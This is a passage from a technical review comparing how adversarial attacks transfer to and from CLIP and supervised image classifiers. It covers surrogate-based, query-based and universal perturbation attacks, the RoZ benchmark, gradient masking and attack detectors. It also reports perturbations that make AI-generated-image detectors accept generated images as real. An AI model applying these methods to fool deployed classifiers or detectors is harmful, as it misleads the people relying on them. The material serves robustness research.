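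In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) also found that standard attacks lose much of their strength when CLIP is the surrogate. They ran three targeted attacks meant to make ImageNet classifiers label every image "hen", first with a supervised ResNet-50 as the surrogate and then with a CLIP ViT-B/32. The last row is their own attack, UnivIntruder, which uses one universal perturbation and a default budget of 32/255.

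| Attack | Average over seven model families, ResNet-50 → CLIP surrogate (%) | ViT targets only, ResNet-50 → CLIP surrogate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit Margin | 40.6 → 9.4 | 24.5 → 23.5 |
| FFT | 65.3 → 11.2 | 26.5 → 23.6 |
| CGNC | 66.9 → 28.2 | 27.5 → 60.7 |
| UnivIntruder | CLIP only: 69.7 | CLIP only: 63.4 |

The ResNet-50 surrogate was trained on the same data as all the targets and, like most of them, is convolutional. CLIP's architecture is closer to that of the vision transformer targets. Against those, two of the attacks did about equally well with either surrogate, and CGNC did much better with CLIP. Against Swin, a transformer with a different layout, switching from ResNet-50 to CLIP cut every attack's success rate by at least half.

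UnivIntruder shows that CLIP can be a strong surrogate without fine-tuning. It compares changes in embeddings instead of the embeddings themselves. For a public image $x$ with description $t_x$, the score of class prompt $t_k$ is

$$\cos\big(\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x),\ \psi(t_k)-\psi(t_x)\big).$$

Subtracting the clean embedding removes much of what is particular to the public image, so the perturbation is more likely to work on other images. Xu and colleagues also rotate, shift, rescale and partly cover the images during the search. On CIFAR-10, the attack averaged about 96% at a budget of 32/255 and 71.1% at 16/255. Most volunteers in their study could see the perturbation at 32/255.

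### From supervised classifiers to CLIP

For the opposite direction, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, attacked 1,000 ImageNet images using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each attack targeted a randomly chosen class, with a budget of 16/255 and 300 steps. They then tested the attacked images on zero-shot CLIP with a ViT-B/32 encoder and on a supervised ViT-B/32.

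| Surrogate | DenseNet-121 (%) | Supervised ViT-B/32 (%) | CLIP ViT-B/32 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 77.9 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| ResNet-50 trained against $L_2$ attacks of size 0.1 | 84.0 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| ResNet-50 trained against $L_2$ attacks of size 1 | 67.0 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

These figures are for the most effective of the three losses they tried. With ordinary cross-entropy and the standard surrogate, the attack made CLIP predict the chosen class only 0.1% of the time, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. An untargeted attack, such as the one Wang and colleagues ran from a ResNet-152, is easier.

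Training the surrogate on slightly perturbed images made its attacks transfer much better. Springer and colleagues argue that this training makes the network rely less on fragile patterns specific to it and more on patterns that other networks also use. With stronger training, the network also stops using fragile patterns that its targets use, and its attacks transfer less well. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) likewise found that adversarially trained surrogates produce more transferable attacks, including between convolutional networks and transformers.

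### Guiding queries with a surrogate

All the attacks above compute a perturbation without feedback from the target. In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker can submit images to the target but sees only the predicted label. Supervised surrogates help the attacker decide which images to submit.

For a direction $\theta$ in pixel space, let $g(\theta)$ be the distance from the original image to the first point along $\theta$ where the label changes. The attacker wants the direction with the smallest $g$, and finds each value of $g$ by binary search, with one query per step. To improve $\theta$, the attacker needs to estimate the gradient of $g$. Without a surrogate, the attacker tries about 200 random directions, using one query for each to check whether moving $\theta$ slightly in that direction increases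 or decreases $g$.

In 150,528 dimensions, this gives a poor estimate. By the formulas of Ma and colleagues, its cosine with the true gradient is about 0.03. The attacker can improve it by adding a gradient computed on a surrogate, using further queries to measure how much $g$ changes along that direction on the target. If the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.05 with the true one, the combined estimate has a cosine of about 0.06, twice the original. A useless surrogate gets a weight near zero and wastes only the few queries used to test it.

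The test used CLIP's ViT-L/14 and 1,000 ImageNet images that CLIP and all five surrogates classified correctly. An attack counted as successful if its perturbation had an $L_2$ norm below 12.27, the norm that results from changing every pixel value by about 8/255.

| Surrogates trained on ImageNet | Success after 1,000 queries (%) | Success after 10,000 queries (%) | Mean $L_2$ norm after 10,000 queries |
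|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 19.4 | 35.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.4 | 51.4 | 18.2 |
| ConViT, a transformer | 29.2 | 58.9 | 14.4 |
| ResNet-50 and ConViT | 31.3 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
| These two and three more transformers | 39.2 | 89.8 | 5.7 |

The attack behind the 89.8% used CLIP's outputs to correct its search thousands of times per image, so the figure is not a transfer rate. It does show that the surrogates' gradients contain some information about CLIP's, but that information could still be far too weak for a perturbation computed without querying CLIP to fool the model.

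The same five surrogates were at least as useful against CLIP as against supervised transformers. They reduced the mean norm after 10,000 queries by a factor of 6.2 for CLIP, 3.8 for Swin and 3.3 for GC ViT. The comparison is rough because the images differed and CLIP's norm was much larger to begin with.

### Detectors of AI-generated images

De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues (2024) tested transfer in both directions in one experiment, reported in *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection*. They attacked eight detectors that label an image as real or AI-generated. Four were convolutional networks, and four used CLIP-style vision transformers with newly trained classification layers. Two of the CLIP-style detectors kept the encoder frozen.

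With white-box access, all three attacks that compute a perturbation for each image succeeded every time on every detector in both families, and a universal perturbation succeeded more than 70% of the time. When perturbations were transferred from one family to the other, the success rate stayed below 46% at the lower attack strength, where the typical pixel change was under about 4/255, and below 64% at roughly twice that.

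Attacks computed on CLIP detectors could make convolutional detectors accept generated images as real. Attacks computed on convolutional detectors mainly made CLIP detectors classify real images as generated, and only when the perturbation was strong enough to visibly degrade the image.

De Rosa and colleagues link the poor transfer to differences between the perturbations. Perturbations crafted against convolutional detectors had more fine detail, while those crafted against CLIP detectors had more of their energy in coarser patterns, with a cross-shaped frequency spectrum that comes from cutting the image into square patches. When the researchers blurred images by removing the finest detail, a CLIP detector needed less detail to reach its best accuracy than a comparable convolutional detector did.

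The type of network does not fully explain which attacks transfer, though. Attacks transferred easily between two ResNet-50 detectors and a ConvNeXt detector, but not from these three to another ResNet-50. The first three had a modified first layer that kept the image at full resolution, while the other ResNet-50 shrank it immediately.

### A moved embedding and a changed label

An attack on a supervised classifier can move CLIP's embedding of an image without changing CLIP's label. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, ECCV 2026) describes A4D, a detector that relies on this movement. A4D checks CLIP's embedding of an image for signs of an attack, without using the classifier the attacker targeted.

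A4D compares an image's embedding with ten prompts, such as "An image with high-frequency noise" and "An image with unnatural texture". It learns from 200 clean images how the ten similarities normally vary together, and it combines them into one score. The researchers attacked four supervised classifiers on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet with smaller images, using a perturbation budget of 8/255 for the attacks that need one. They measured the chance that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, which would be 50% for guessing.

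For PGD, this figure was between 95.4% and 99.7%, depending on the classifier, but it was only 62.8% to 86.3% for DeepFool and C&W. Krakover and colleagues found that perturbations from DeepFool and C&W follow the edges in the image, which makes them look less like noise. The size of the perturbations could matter too, since both attacks search for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

Much of this detection doesn't require CLIP to be vulnerable to the attack. A simple noise estimate, which uses no neural network, scored 87.3% to 97.4% on the same PGD attacks but did no better than guessing on DeepFool and C&W, so CLIP does respond to some perturbations that the estimate misses. Prompt wording also mattered. "A noisy image" was useless, and the researchers chose the ten prompts by how well they worked on validation images.

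Krakover and colleagues measured how far the embeddings moved, not whether CLIP's label changed. In the earlier dog example, "dog" leads "cat" by 0.04 and the two text embeddings have a cosine of 0.8. Suppose that a transferred perturbation turns the image embedding by 20 degrees in some direction $n$. By the formula for embedding attacks, the new lead is

$$0.94\times0.04+0.34\;n\cdot(w_{\text{dog}}-w_{\text{cat}}).$$

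The label changes only if $n$ has a cosine of about −0.17 or lower with the difference between the two text vectors. For a random direction in 512 dimensions, this cosine has a standard deviation of 0.044, so −0.17 is about four standard deviations below zero. With 1,000 classes there are more class boundaries to cross, and a transferred perturbation is not random, but a large movement in embedding space does not by itself show that the attack succeeded.

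Springer and colleagues also perturbed one image until the surrogate's features resembled those of a second, then measured the cosine similarity between the two images' CLIP embeddings. The similarity was 0.529 with the standard surrogate and 0.613 with a slightly robust one. They describe this transfer to CLIP as high. But CLIP's embeddings of unrelated photographs already tend to have a large positive cosine similarity, so the increase of 0.084 is more informative than the similarity itself. On the supervised ViT, the similarity rose by 0.14, from 0.066 to 0.206. In the CIFAR-10 version of the experiment, the similarity on CLIP barely changed, from 0.768 to at most 0.773.

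### Why attacks cross poorly

Architecture explains much of the difficulty of transfer. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) found very little transfer between vision transformers and a family of large convolutional networks, so transfer can be poor even when neither model is CLIP. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found that attacks transferred poorly from convolutional networks to transformers, but better in the other direction. The paper suggests that transformers depend less on fine, noise-like detail. Patch size also matters. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023), attacks transferred very easily between transformers with the same patch size.

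The experiments with CLIP show the same pattern. MF-CLIP, which uses a ResNet-50 backbone, lowered the accuracy of convolutional ImageNet classifiers by 57 to 60 points but that of a ViT-B/16 by only 24.9. In Springer and colleagues' experiment, most of the drop in attack success occurred between DenseNet-121 and the supervised ViT, neither of which had CLIP's training.

But architecture can't explain why the supervised ViT-B/32 was easier to attack than CLIP's ViT-B/32, or why CLIP's ResNet-50 was a worse surrogate than the one trained on ImageNet. In both cases, the CLIP model learned from different images than the supervised model, and from captions instead of class labels.

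*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that attacks transfer because models learn the same fragile but useful patterns from similar data. Its experiment used a ResNet-50 to perturb images towards wrong classes, relabelled them with those classes, and trained five architectures on the result. Attacks from the ResNet-50 transferred more often to the architectures that did better on ordinary test images after this training. The web images CLIP was trained on may contain different patterns of this kind from those in ImageNet.

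Training two models on the same data does not guarantee that adversarial examples will transfer between them. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an experiment that added artificial patterns to the training images. Two types of model trained on the same altered data were both easy to fool, but with different perturbations. A difference in training objective could also reduce transfer by changing which patterns a network learns. Training on captions rewards a network for recognising much that a class label leaves out, such as the background or the style of a picture.

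When Inkawhich and colleagues added DINOv2, which learned without captions or labels, to their CLIP surrogates, the attack became stronger against other CLIP models. DINOv2 differs from CLIP in both training objective and training data, so neither difference seems to prevent transfer entirely. Separating their effects would require training the same architecture on the same images twice, once with captions and once with class labels, and testing each network's attacks on the other.

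## CLIP and supervised classifiers under the same attacks

The broadest direct comparison of CLIP and supervised classifiers on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 is RoZ ("Robustness on Zero-shot"), a benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in 2024. They conclude that CLIP is more vulnerable than supervised classifiers with the same architecture. Perturbations computed on supervised classifiers often fail on CLIP, but this does not show which kind of model is easier to fool when both face the same attacker.

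This runs against CLIP's reputation for robustness. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reported that zero-shot CLIP shrinks the "robustness gap" of ImageNet classifiers by up to 75%, but that result concerns natural distribution shift, meaning unaltered images that differ from ImageNet's in style or source. RoZ reports the same advantage on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, where CLIP's ResNet-50 scores 60.5% and the supervised ResNet-50 scores 35.1%. Wang and colleagues suspect that part of this lead comes from similar images in CLIP's training data. Nobody chose the ImageNet-R images to fool a particular model, so accuracy on them doesn't measure robustness to attacks.

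### What RoZ compares

RoZ pairs four CLIP image encoders (ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16) with supervised networks of the same architecture. CLIP always uses its zero-shot head. The supervised networks use their own last layer on ImageNet and a linear probe on CIFAR-10, whose classes they did not learn in training.

In RoZ, Wang and colleagues ran ten untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet validation images and all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Four are white-box attacks (FGSM, BIM, MIM and DeepFool), and four are transfer attacks from a ResNet-152 (FGSM, BIM, MIM and DIM, which adds input diversity to momentum). The other two, NES and SPSA, are query attacks that estimate the gradient from random changes to the image. For each attack, RoZ gives the accuracy left at a budget of 8/255 and the median minimal perturbation. RoZ also includes a different kind of attack, in which misleading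 words are written on the images.

The argument that CLIP is more vulnerable than supervised classifiers depends on three claims: CLIP breaks more easily under white-box attacks, it keeps less accuracy under transfer and query attacks, and CIFAR-10 shows the same trends as ImageNet. The results support some of these claims better than others.

### The average mostly reflects clean accuracy

Averaged over the four pairs, accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images is 78.8% for the supervised networks and 63.1% for CLIP, a gap of 15.7 points. On attacked images, averaged over the ten attacks and the same pairs, accuracy falls to 40.8% and 31.6%, and the gap narrows to 9.2 points. Relative to their accuracy on unaltered images, the supervised networks lose 48% and CLIP loses 50%.

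Wang and colleagues use two measures that treat clean accuracy differently. "Relative robustness" is the plain difference between two models' accuracies on the altered images. "Effective robustness" is

$$\mathrm{acc}_2-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is a model's accuracy on ordinary images, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the altered ones, and $\beta$ gives the accuracy on altered images that one would expect from a typical ImageNet model with the same $\mathrm{acc}_1$. Under the ten attacks, they find that CLIP is about equal to the supervised networks in effective robustness and worse in relative robustness.

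Whether CLIP or the supervised classifiers are more robust overall depends on whether CLIP's lower clean accuracy counts as a weakness. It does for a user who only wants as many correct answers as possible under attack, but it doesn't show whether a small perturbation changes CLIP's answer more easily than a supervised classifier's. Results also differ widely between attacks, and CLIP does better under some of them, which the average doesn't show.

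### White-box attacks on ImageNet

A budget of 8/255 is too large to separate the models, except for the transformers under FGSM. BIM leaves every CLIP encoder with 0% accuracy and the supervised networks with at most 2.1%. FGSM, which takes only one step, leaves all four ResNets with between 5.9% and 8.6%, the supervised transformers with 16.1% and 22.0%, and CLIP's transformers with 6.7% and 10.2%.

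The minimal perturbations are more informative. The table gives DeepFool's medians, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

| Architecture | Supervised | CLIP | Ratio | Ratio after a rough correction for clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0020 | 0.0002 | 10 | 4.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.0022 | 0.0003 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.0049 | 0.0008 | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.0040 | 0.0009 | 4.4 | 2.8 |

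The correction is necessary because the medians cover all images and appear to count those the model misclassified before the attack as needing no change. In one transfer result, the supervised ResNet-50 still classified 47.9% of the images correctly under MIM at 8/255 (0.031), which is 63% of those it originally got right. The median over only the images it originally got right would therefore be above 0.031, but the reported median is 0.030.

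If misclassified images count as zero, the median is the perturbation size at which accuracy falls to 50%. A model with clean accuracy $A$ reaches that point when the attack has fooled a share

$$q=\frac{A-0.5}{A}$$

of its correct answers. For the supervised ResNet-50, $q$ is 34%. For CLIP's ResNet-50, which starts at 59.85%, it is only 16%. The reported medians thus compare the most fragile third of one model's correct answers with the most fragile sixth of the other's. If the perturbations needed are spread evenly between zero and those points, this alone makes the supervised network look about twice as robust. The last column divides that effect out.

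The corrected ratios are approximate, as are the original ones, because 0.0002 could be rounded from anything between 0.00015 and 0.00025. A comparison that needs no correction gives a similar result. RoZ includes a larger CLIP ResNet, the ResNet50x16, whose clean accuracy of 70.7% is not far below the supervised ResNet-50's 76.1%. The ResNet50x16's median is 0.0005, a quarter of the supervised network's.

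DeepFool also flatters the supervised transformers somewhat. It leaves the supervised ViT-B/32 with 9.3% accuracy at 8/255, while BIM leaves 2.1%, so DeepFool missed some adversarial examples that exist. BIM's median for that network is 0.004 instead of 0.0049. (The table of results also has a MIM median of 0.025 for the supervised ResNet-101, more than ten times BIM's. That is probably a misprint.)

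### A check at a smaller budget

*Battle of the Backbones* (2023), a large comparison of pre-trained vision networks, provides an independent check. It tests networks on ImageNet using 20-step PGD with budgets of 1/255 and 2/255, which are small enough for networks to keep some accuracy. Its CLIP networks were pre-trained on LAION's image-caption pairs and then fine-tuned on ImageNet labels, so they don't use the zero-shot head.

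| Network | Training before or besides ImageNet's 1,000 classes | Clean (%) | 1/255 (%) | 2/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | none | 80.38 | 28.79 | 13.25 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | captions | 80.55 | 32.78 | 18.55 |
| ViT-Base, supervised | none | 79.15 | 27.08 | 9.54 |
| ViT-Base, supervised | ImageNet-21k labels | 84.53 | 23.04 | 6.92 |
| ViT-Base, CLIP | captions | 85.19 | 47.91 | 28.35 |

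The supervised transformers keep 23% to 27% accuracy at a budget of 1/255. At the same budget, the PGD attack of Nie and colleagues left zero-shot CLIP's ViT-B/16 with 0.0%, although it took only 10 steps, fewer than the attack on the supervised models. This agrees with RoZ's finding that zero-shot CLIP is easier to fool on ImageNet than a supervised network when the attacker has white-box access.

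The CLIP networks in the table, however, are more robust than the supervised ones. The difference is small for ResNet-50 and large for ViT-Base, where CLIP keeps 56% of its clean accuracy at 1/255 and the supervised networks keep 27% and 34%. Training on captions first therefore does not necessarily make a network less robust once it has also trained on labels. The networks come from different sources and were trained differently, which may explain some of the gap. Twenty steps of PGD may also have been too few to find every adversarial example for the CLIP networks.

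Judging by the same results, RoZ's supervised transformers were probably first trained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes, although Wang and colleagues describe all their supervised networks as trained on ILSVRC 2012, the much smaller 1,000-class version of ImageNet. RoZ's supervised ViT-B/16 has a clean accuracy of 84.20%, close to the 84.53% of the ViT-Base first trained on ImageNet-21k and well above the 79.15% of the ViT-Base trained on 1,000 classes alone. RoZ's ViT-B/32 was most likely trained on the larger set too, since it is only 5.5 points less accurate than the ViT-B/16 despite its coarser patches.

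This extra training gives the supervised transformers a higher starting accuracy, which inflates their lead in any plain comparison of accuracy. It probably doesn't explain their larger minimal perturbations, because in *Battle of the Backbones*, a ViT-Base, a smaller transformer and a ConvNeXt were each slightly less robust with the extra labels than without them.

### Different preprocessing

Some of the gap between the transformers could come from preprocessing. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) found that CLIP's transformers tend to handle random noise worse than supervised transformers, and traced the difference to the constants that normalise the input. CLIP divides its pixel values by a standard deviation of about 0.27, while many supervised transformers divide by 0.5, so the same pixel change is almost twice as large when it reaches CLIP's first layer. Switching CLIP's transformers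 to the constants used by those supervised transformers made them more robust to noise.

If the effect carries over to adversarial perturbations, and if RoZ's supervised transformers divide by 0.5, it would account for a factor of up to 1.9, which would reduce the corrected ratio for ViT-B/16 from 2.8 to about 1.5. But a network's first-layer weights can offset its input scale, so the true effect may be smaller. The constants cannot explain the gap between the ResNets, because supervised ResNets usually divide by about 0.225, which magnifies a perturbation more than CLIP's 0.27 does.

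### Query attacks on ImageNet

The query attack results support Wang and colleagues most clearly. The table shows the accuracy remaining after the NES attack at 8/255 and the drop as a share of clean accuracy. SPSA's results are nearly the same.

| Architecture | Supervised, accuracy left (%) | Supervised, share lost (%) | CLIP, accuracy left (%) | CLIP, share lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 57.9 | 24 | 30.5 | 49 |
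| ResNet-101 | 57.5 | 25 | 36.2 | 42 |
| ViT-B/32 | 72.0 | 9 | 41.0 | 35 |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.5 | 10 | 42.8 | 36 |

CLIP loses more accuracy in every pair, and the difference is far too large for sampling error on 1,000 images to explain. NES queries the target directly, so similarity between target and surrogate can't account for it either.

These attacks were weak, though, because they ran for only 12 steps and a gradient estimated from random changes is very noisy in 150,528 dimensions. They mostly measure how fast the loss rises close to the original image. An attack that uses only the predicted label can rank the models differently. When run without a surrogate, the label-only attack by Ma and colleagues found much larger perturbations for CLIP than for supervised transformers, although on different images.

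### Transfer attacks on ImageNet

With a supervised ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the ranking of the ResNets reverses. The table gives results for MIM.

| Architecture | Supervised, clean → attacked (%) | Share lost (%) | CLIP, clean → attacked (%) | Share lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.13 → 47.90 | 37.1 | 59.85 → 52.30 | 12.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 76.20 → 44.50 | 41.6 | 62.32 → 54.80 | 12.1 |
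| ViT-B/32 | 78.73 → 76.50 | 2.8 | 63.40 → 61.10 | 3.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.20 → 79.30 | 5.8 | 66.94 → 62.60 | 6.5 |

The supervised ResNets lose a share of their accuracy about three times as large as CLIP's ResNets do. Both CLIP ResNets end up more accurate than the supervised ones, although they were about 15 points less accurate before the attack. Under the other three transfer attacks, the supervised ResNets also lose a larger share of their accuracy, 26% to 39% compared with 9% to 13% for CLIP's.

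The attacks barely affect the transformers, and which model loses more accuracy depends on the attack. FGSM lowers accuracy by 3.1% for the supervised ViT-B/32 and 3.8% for CLIP's ViT-B/32, while BIM lowers it by 2.2% and 0.9%, respectively.

These shares compare clean accuracy on all 50,000 validation images with attacked accuracy on only 1,000 of them, and the sampling error of two or three points is as large as most of the transformers' losses. RoZ also reports some clean accuracies inconsistently. One table lists 66.94% for CLIP's ViT-B/16 and another lists 68.43%. Using the second figure would raise the model's loss under MIM from 6.5% to 8.5%. The transformer results are best read as a tie, but the gap between the ResNets is too wide for either problem to matter.

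RoZ shows that an attacker who has only an ordinary ImageNet ResNet does more damage to another ImageNet ResNet than to a CLIP ResNet. This does not show that CLIP's ResNets are more robust, because the surrogate is more similar to the supervised networks. It belongs to the same family as the supervised ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 and, if it was trained on ImageNet labels, as is usual, it learned the same task from the same photographs. CLIP's ResNets have a modified architecture and learned from different data. Attacks made with a CLIP encoder as the surrogate would probably do more damage to CLIP's ResNets than to the supervised ones.

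The medians for the transformers are of little use here. The median is the size of pixel change at which accuracy falls to 50%. Under BIM, it is 0.800 for the supervised ViT-B/16 and 0.221 for CLIP. A change of 0.800 is four-fifths of the full pixel range and would make most pictures unrecognisable. CLIP starts at 67% accuracy, so it reaches 50% sooner as the images become unreadable.

### The ranking changes on CIFAR-10

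Wang and colleagues write that the CIFAR-10 trends resemble those on ImageNet and that CLIP is more vulnerable under transfer and query attacks. Their results support this for the transformers but contradict it for the ResNets.

| Architecture | Model | DeepFool, median | MIM transfer, accuracy left (%) | NES, accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | supervised, with probe | 0.0001 | 36.0 | 1.1 |
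| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 0.0002 | 60.0 | 17.7 |
| ResNet-101 | supervised, with probe | 0.0002 | 45.9 | 3.0 |
| ResNet-101 | CLIP | 0.0004 | 69.4 | 33.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | supervised, with probe | 0.0106 | 94.1 | 87.3 |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP | 0.0020 | 83.9 | 61.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | supervised, with probe | 0.0026 | 94.3 | 83.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 0.0020 | 85.2 | 62.8 |

CLIP's ResNets lead by 24 points under MIM. The table of attack results omits clean CIFAR-10 accuracies, which are needed to calculate the exact share of accuracy each model lost. But a zero-shot ResNet is almost certainly less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images than a probe trained on CIFAR-10 labels. If so, the lead of CLIP's ResNets is even wider when measured by the share of clean accuracy kept.

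A surrogate that resembles the supervised ResNets could again explain the transfer results, but not the DeepFool and NES results, because those attacks target each model directly. Under NES, the supervised ResNets keep almost no accuracy, while CLIP's keep 18% and 34%. The DeepFool medians also suggest that CLIP's ResNets are more robust. Rounding alone could account for the difference between 0.0001 and 0.0002, but the gap for ResNet-101 is more reliable.

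This reversal is surprising given *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025), which compared supervised ResNets with ResNets trained without labels. It found that robustness on ImageNet largely carried over to other datasets when the researchers trained a linear probe on the frozen features. If the same pattern held here, the supervised ResNets should have kept their white-box lead over CLIP. However, RoZ tests CLIP with a zero-shot head, so the models differ in their heads as well as their encoders, and moving from ImageNet's thousand similar classes to CIFAR-10's ten broad ones may help one kind of head more than the other.

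Among the transformers, the supervised networks are still more robust than CLIP. The supervised ViT-B/32's median is five times CLIP's, while the supervised ViT-B/16's is only 1.3 times CLIP's.

### A supervised network that only looks robust

The supervised ViT-B/16 has the strangest results in RoZ. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with full white-box access, its accuracy is 91.3% under FGSM, 91.1% under BIM and 91.2% under MIM. DeepFool reduces its accuracy to 0%. The first three results alone would make it one of the most robust classifiers ever tested, even though it had no adversarial training.

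This network's robust accuracy at 8/255 is 0%, because DeepFool found an adversarial perturbation within that limit for every image. Half of the images needed a perturbation of no more than 0.0026, about two-thirds of 1/255. BIM's budget was twelve times that median and allowed all of DeepFool's perturbations, but BIM failed to find them, so its result overstates the network's robustness.

This is gradient masking. A second symptom is that the query attacks NES and SPSA, which estimate the gradient, reduced accuracy to about 84%, further than BIM did using the actual gradient.

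A likely cause is an overconfident probe. This would make the cross-entropy gradient vanish for FGSM, BIM and MIM but would not affect DeepFool, which uses differences between scores. Query attacks also rely on the loss, which would explain why NES did only slightly better than BIM. The results don't rule out a programming error that blocked the gradient of the loss, which would have similar effects. Running BIM again with a margin loss would distinguish between these two explanations.

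The error is large enough to change the overall result on CIFAR-10. Averaged over all ten attacks and four pairs, the supervised networks score 46.7% and CLIP 42.7%. Replacing the three suspect figures with zero lowers the supervised average to 39.8%, below CLIP's. Zero may be too low for FGSM, because a single-step attack can fail. But if only the BIM and MIM figures are set to zero, the supervised average is 42.1%, still slightly below CLIP's. The average over RoZ's ten attacks is therefore not good evidence that CLIP is more vulnerable on CIFAR-10.

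Wang and colleagues reported this network's median perturbations only for DeepFool, so a reader who looks just at accuracy could easily miss the problem. The ImageNet results show no similar problem, since BIM reduced the accuracy of all the supervised networks to nearly zero.

### Learned prompts make little difference

Wang and colleagues also tested whether better prompts would make CLIP more robust. Their CLIP-Auto replaces the hand-written templates with learned ones, each made of four words or word fragments followed by the class name. The search starts from "A photo of a". At each step, it uses gradients to shortlist 20 replacements for one of the four positions and keeps those that most reduce the classification loss on ImageNet training images. The learned templates are often odd, such as "lovely picture show the". CLIP-Auto averages the text embeddings of 7 to 186 prompts per class,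 depending on the encoder.

The learned prompts raise clean accuracy on ImageNet by one to three points for the four main encoders. They change almost nothing under attack. DeepFool's medians stay the same for both ResNets and rise by 0.0001 for the two transformers. Accuracy under NES rises by one to three points for three encoders and falls by 2.5 points for ViT-B/16.

From this, the researchers conclude that the image representation matters most and that the prompts have limited impact. But the experiment shows only that rewording the prompts for accuracy doesn't make the model more robust. CLIP-Auto looks for words that lower the loss on clean images, so it doesn't optimize for robustness, and its class vectors still come from CLIP's text encoder. The experiment doesn't test a head built in another way.

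Their explanation for CLIP's vulnerability, that its pre-training included no adversarial examples, is weaker. The supervised networks in RoZ weren't trained on adversarial examples either, so this can explain why both kinds of model are fragile, but not why one is more fragile than the other.

### CLIP against a network trained to resist attacks

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, reached the opposite conclusion to RoZ. They used CLIP to check whether images produced by their generator still showed the right class, so they wanted to know how easily CLIP could be fooled. They compared it with XCiT-L12, an adversarially trained transformer from the RobustBench leaderboard, using an attack that repeated FGSM steps towards a chosen wrong class.

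| Steps | CLIP, true class (%) | CLIP, target class (%) | XCiT-L12, true class (%) | XCiT-L12, target class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5 | 0.5 | 74.4 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 50.8 | 9.9 | 40.7 | 20.1 |
| 40 | 40.1 | 13.6 | 25.6 | 31.2 |
| 60 | 21.8 | 21.4 | 14.1 | 47.6 |
| 80 | 18.1 | 33.4 | 13.4 | 52.1 |

The wrong class overtakes the right one within 40 steps for XCiT-L12 but only after 60 steps for CLIP, so the researchers conclude that CLIP is more robust. They call the experiments quick and acknowledge that the attack eventually succeeds against CLIP too.

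The result is hard to accept as a measure of robustness. The target class started with a probability of 7.3% on XCiT-L12 and 0.5% on CLIP, so the attack had to raise it more on CLIP. The number of steps also doesn't measure how much the image changed, and the table does not give the size of the final changes. Some of the table's figures look misplaced. It lists a target loss of 1.540 for CLIP after 80 steps. If the loss is cross-entropy on a single image, this corresponds to a probability of 21.4%, which the table lists for step 60.

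Schlarmann and colleagues tested CLIP on ImageNet with stronger attacks, using two APGD attacks at 2/255. Undefended CLIP lost all its accuracy, while versions of CLIP trained on adversarial examples kept a substantial part of theirs. If undefended CLIP appears more robust than an adversarially trained network under some attack, that attack is most likely weak against CLIP.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also suggest that operators could protect CLIP by masking its gradients. This would hinder attacks that need gradients, but the query attacks in RoZ work without them. One of these, NES, reduced the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/32 on ImageNet from 63.4% to 41.0%.

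### Outlier detection at 1/255

Fort compared CLIP with a supervised transformer, a ViT-L/16 fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, on the task described earlier of telling CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images. The attacker alters CIFAR-10 images to make the detector take them for CIFAR-100 images. CLIP's score is the image's cosine similarity to the best-matching CIFAR-100 class name minus its cosine similarity to the best-matching CIFAR-10 class name. The supervised transformer used three scores. The first two were its highest class probability and the Mahalanobis distance from the image's features to the nearest class average, which accounts for how the features normally vary. The third was a relative version of the Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to the average of the whole dataset.

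| Detector | Correct rankings before the attack (%) | After the attack at 1/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, class names | 94.68 | below 10 |
| ViT-L/16, highest class probability | 94.28 | 27.48 |
| ViT-L/16, Mahalanobis distance | 97.98 | 41.33 |
| ViT-L/16, relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.11 | 71.84 |

CLIP did worst by a wide margin. Its lower starting performance can't explain this, because the detector that uses the highest class probability started at almost the same level. After the attack, CLIP scored an altered CIFAR-10 image as more typical of CIFAR-100 than a real CIFAR-100 image in over 90% of comparisons.

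However, changing only the score moved the same transformer's result from 27% to 72%, a wider range than the gap between CLIP and the transformer's worst score. CLIP's score is a difference between two cosines, which an attacker can optimize directly to reach the boundary. Class probabilities can saturate and hide the gradient, so the attack on the transformer may have been less effective. The experiment also used only 128 attacked images, and the transformer had trained on CIFAR-100 labels while CLIP had only the class names. The experiment adds to the evidence that CLIP as normally used fails at very small perturbation budgets, but it doesn't show how much of that weakness comes from the encoder.

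### Newer comparisons

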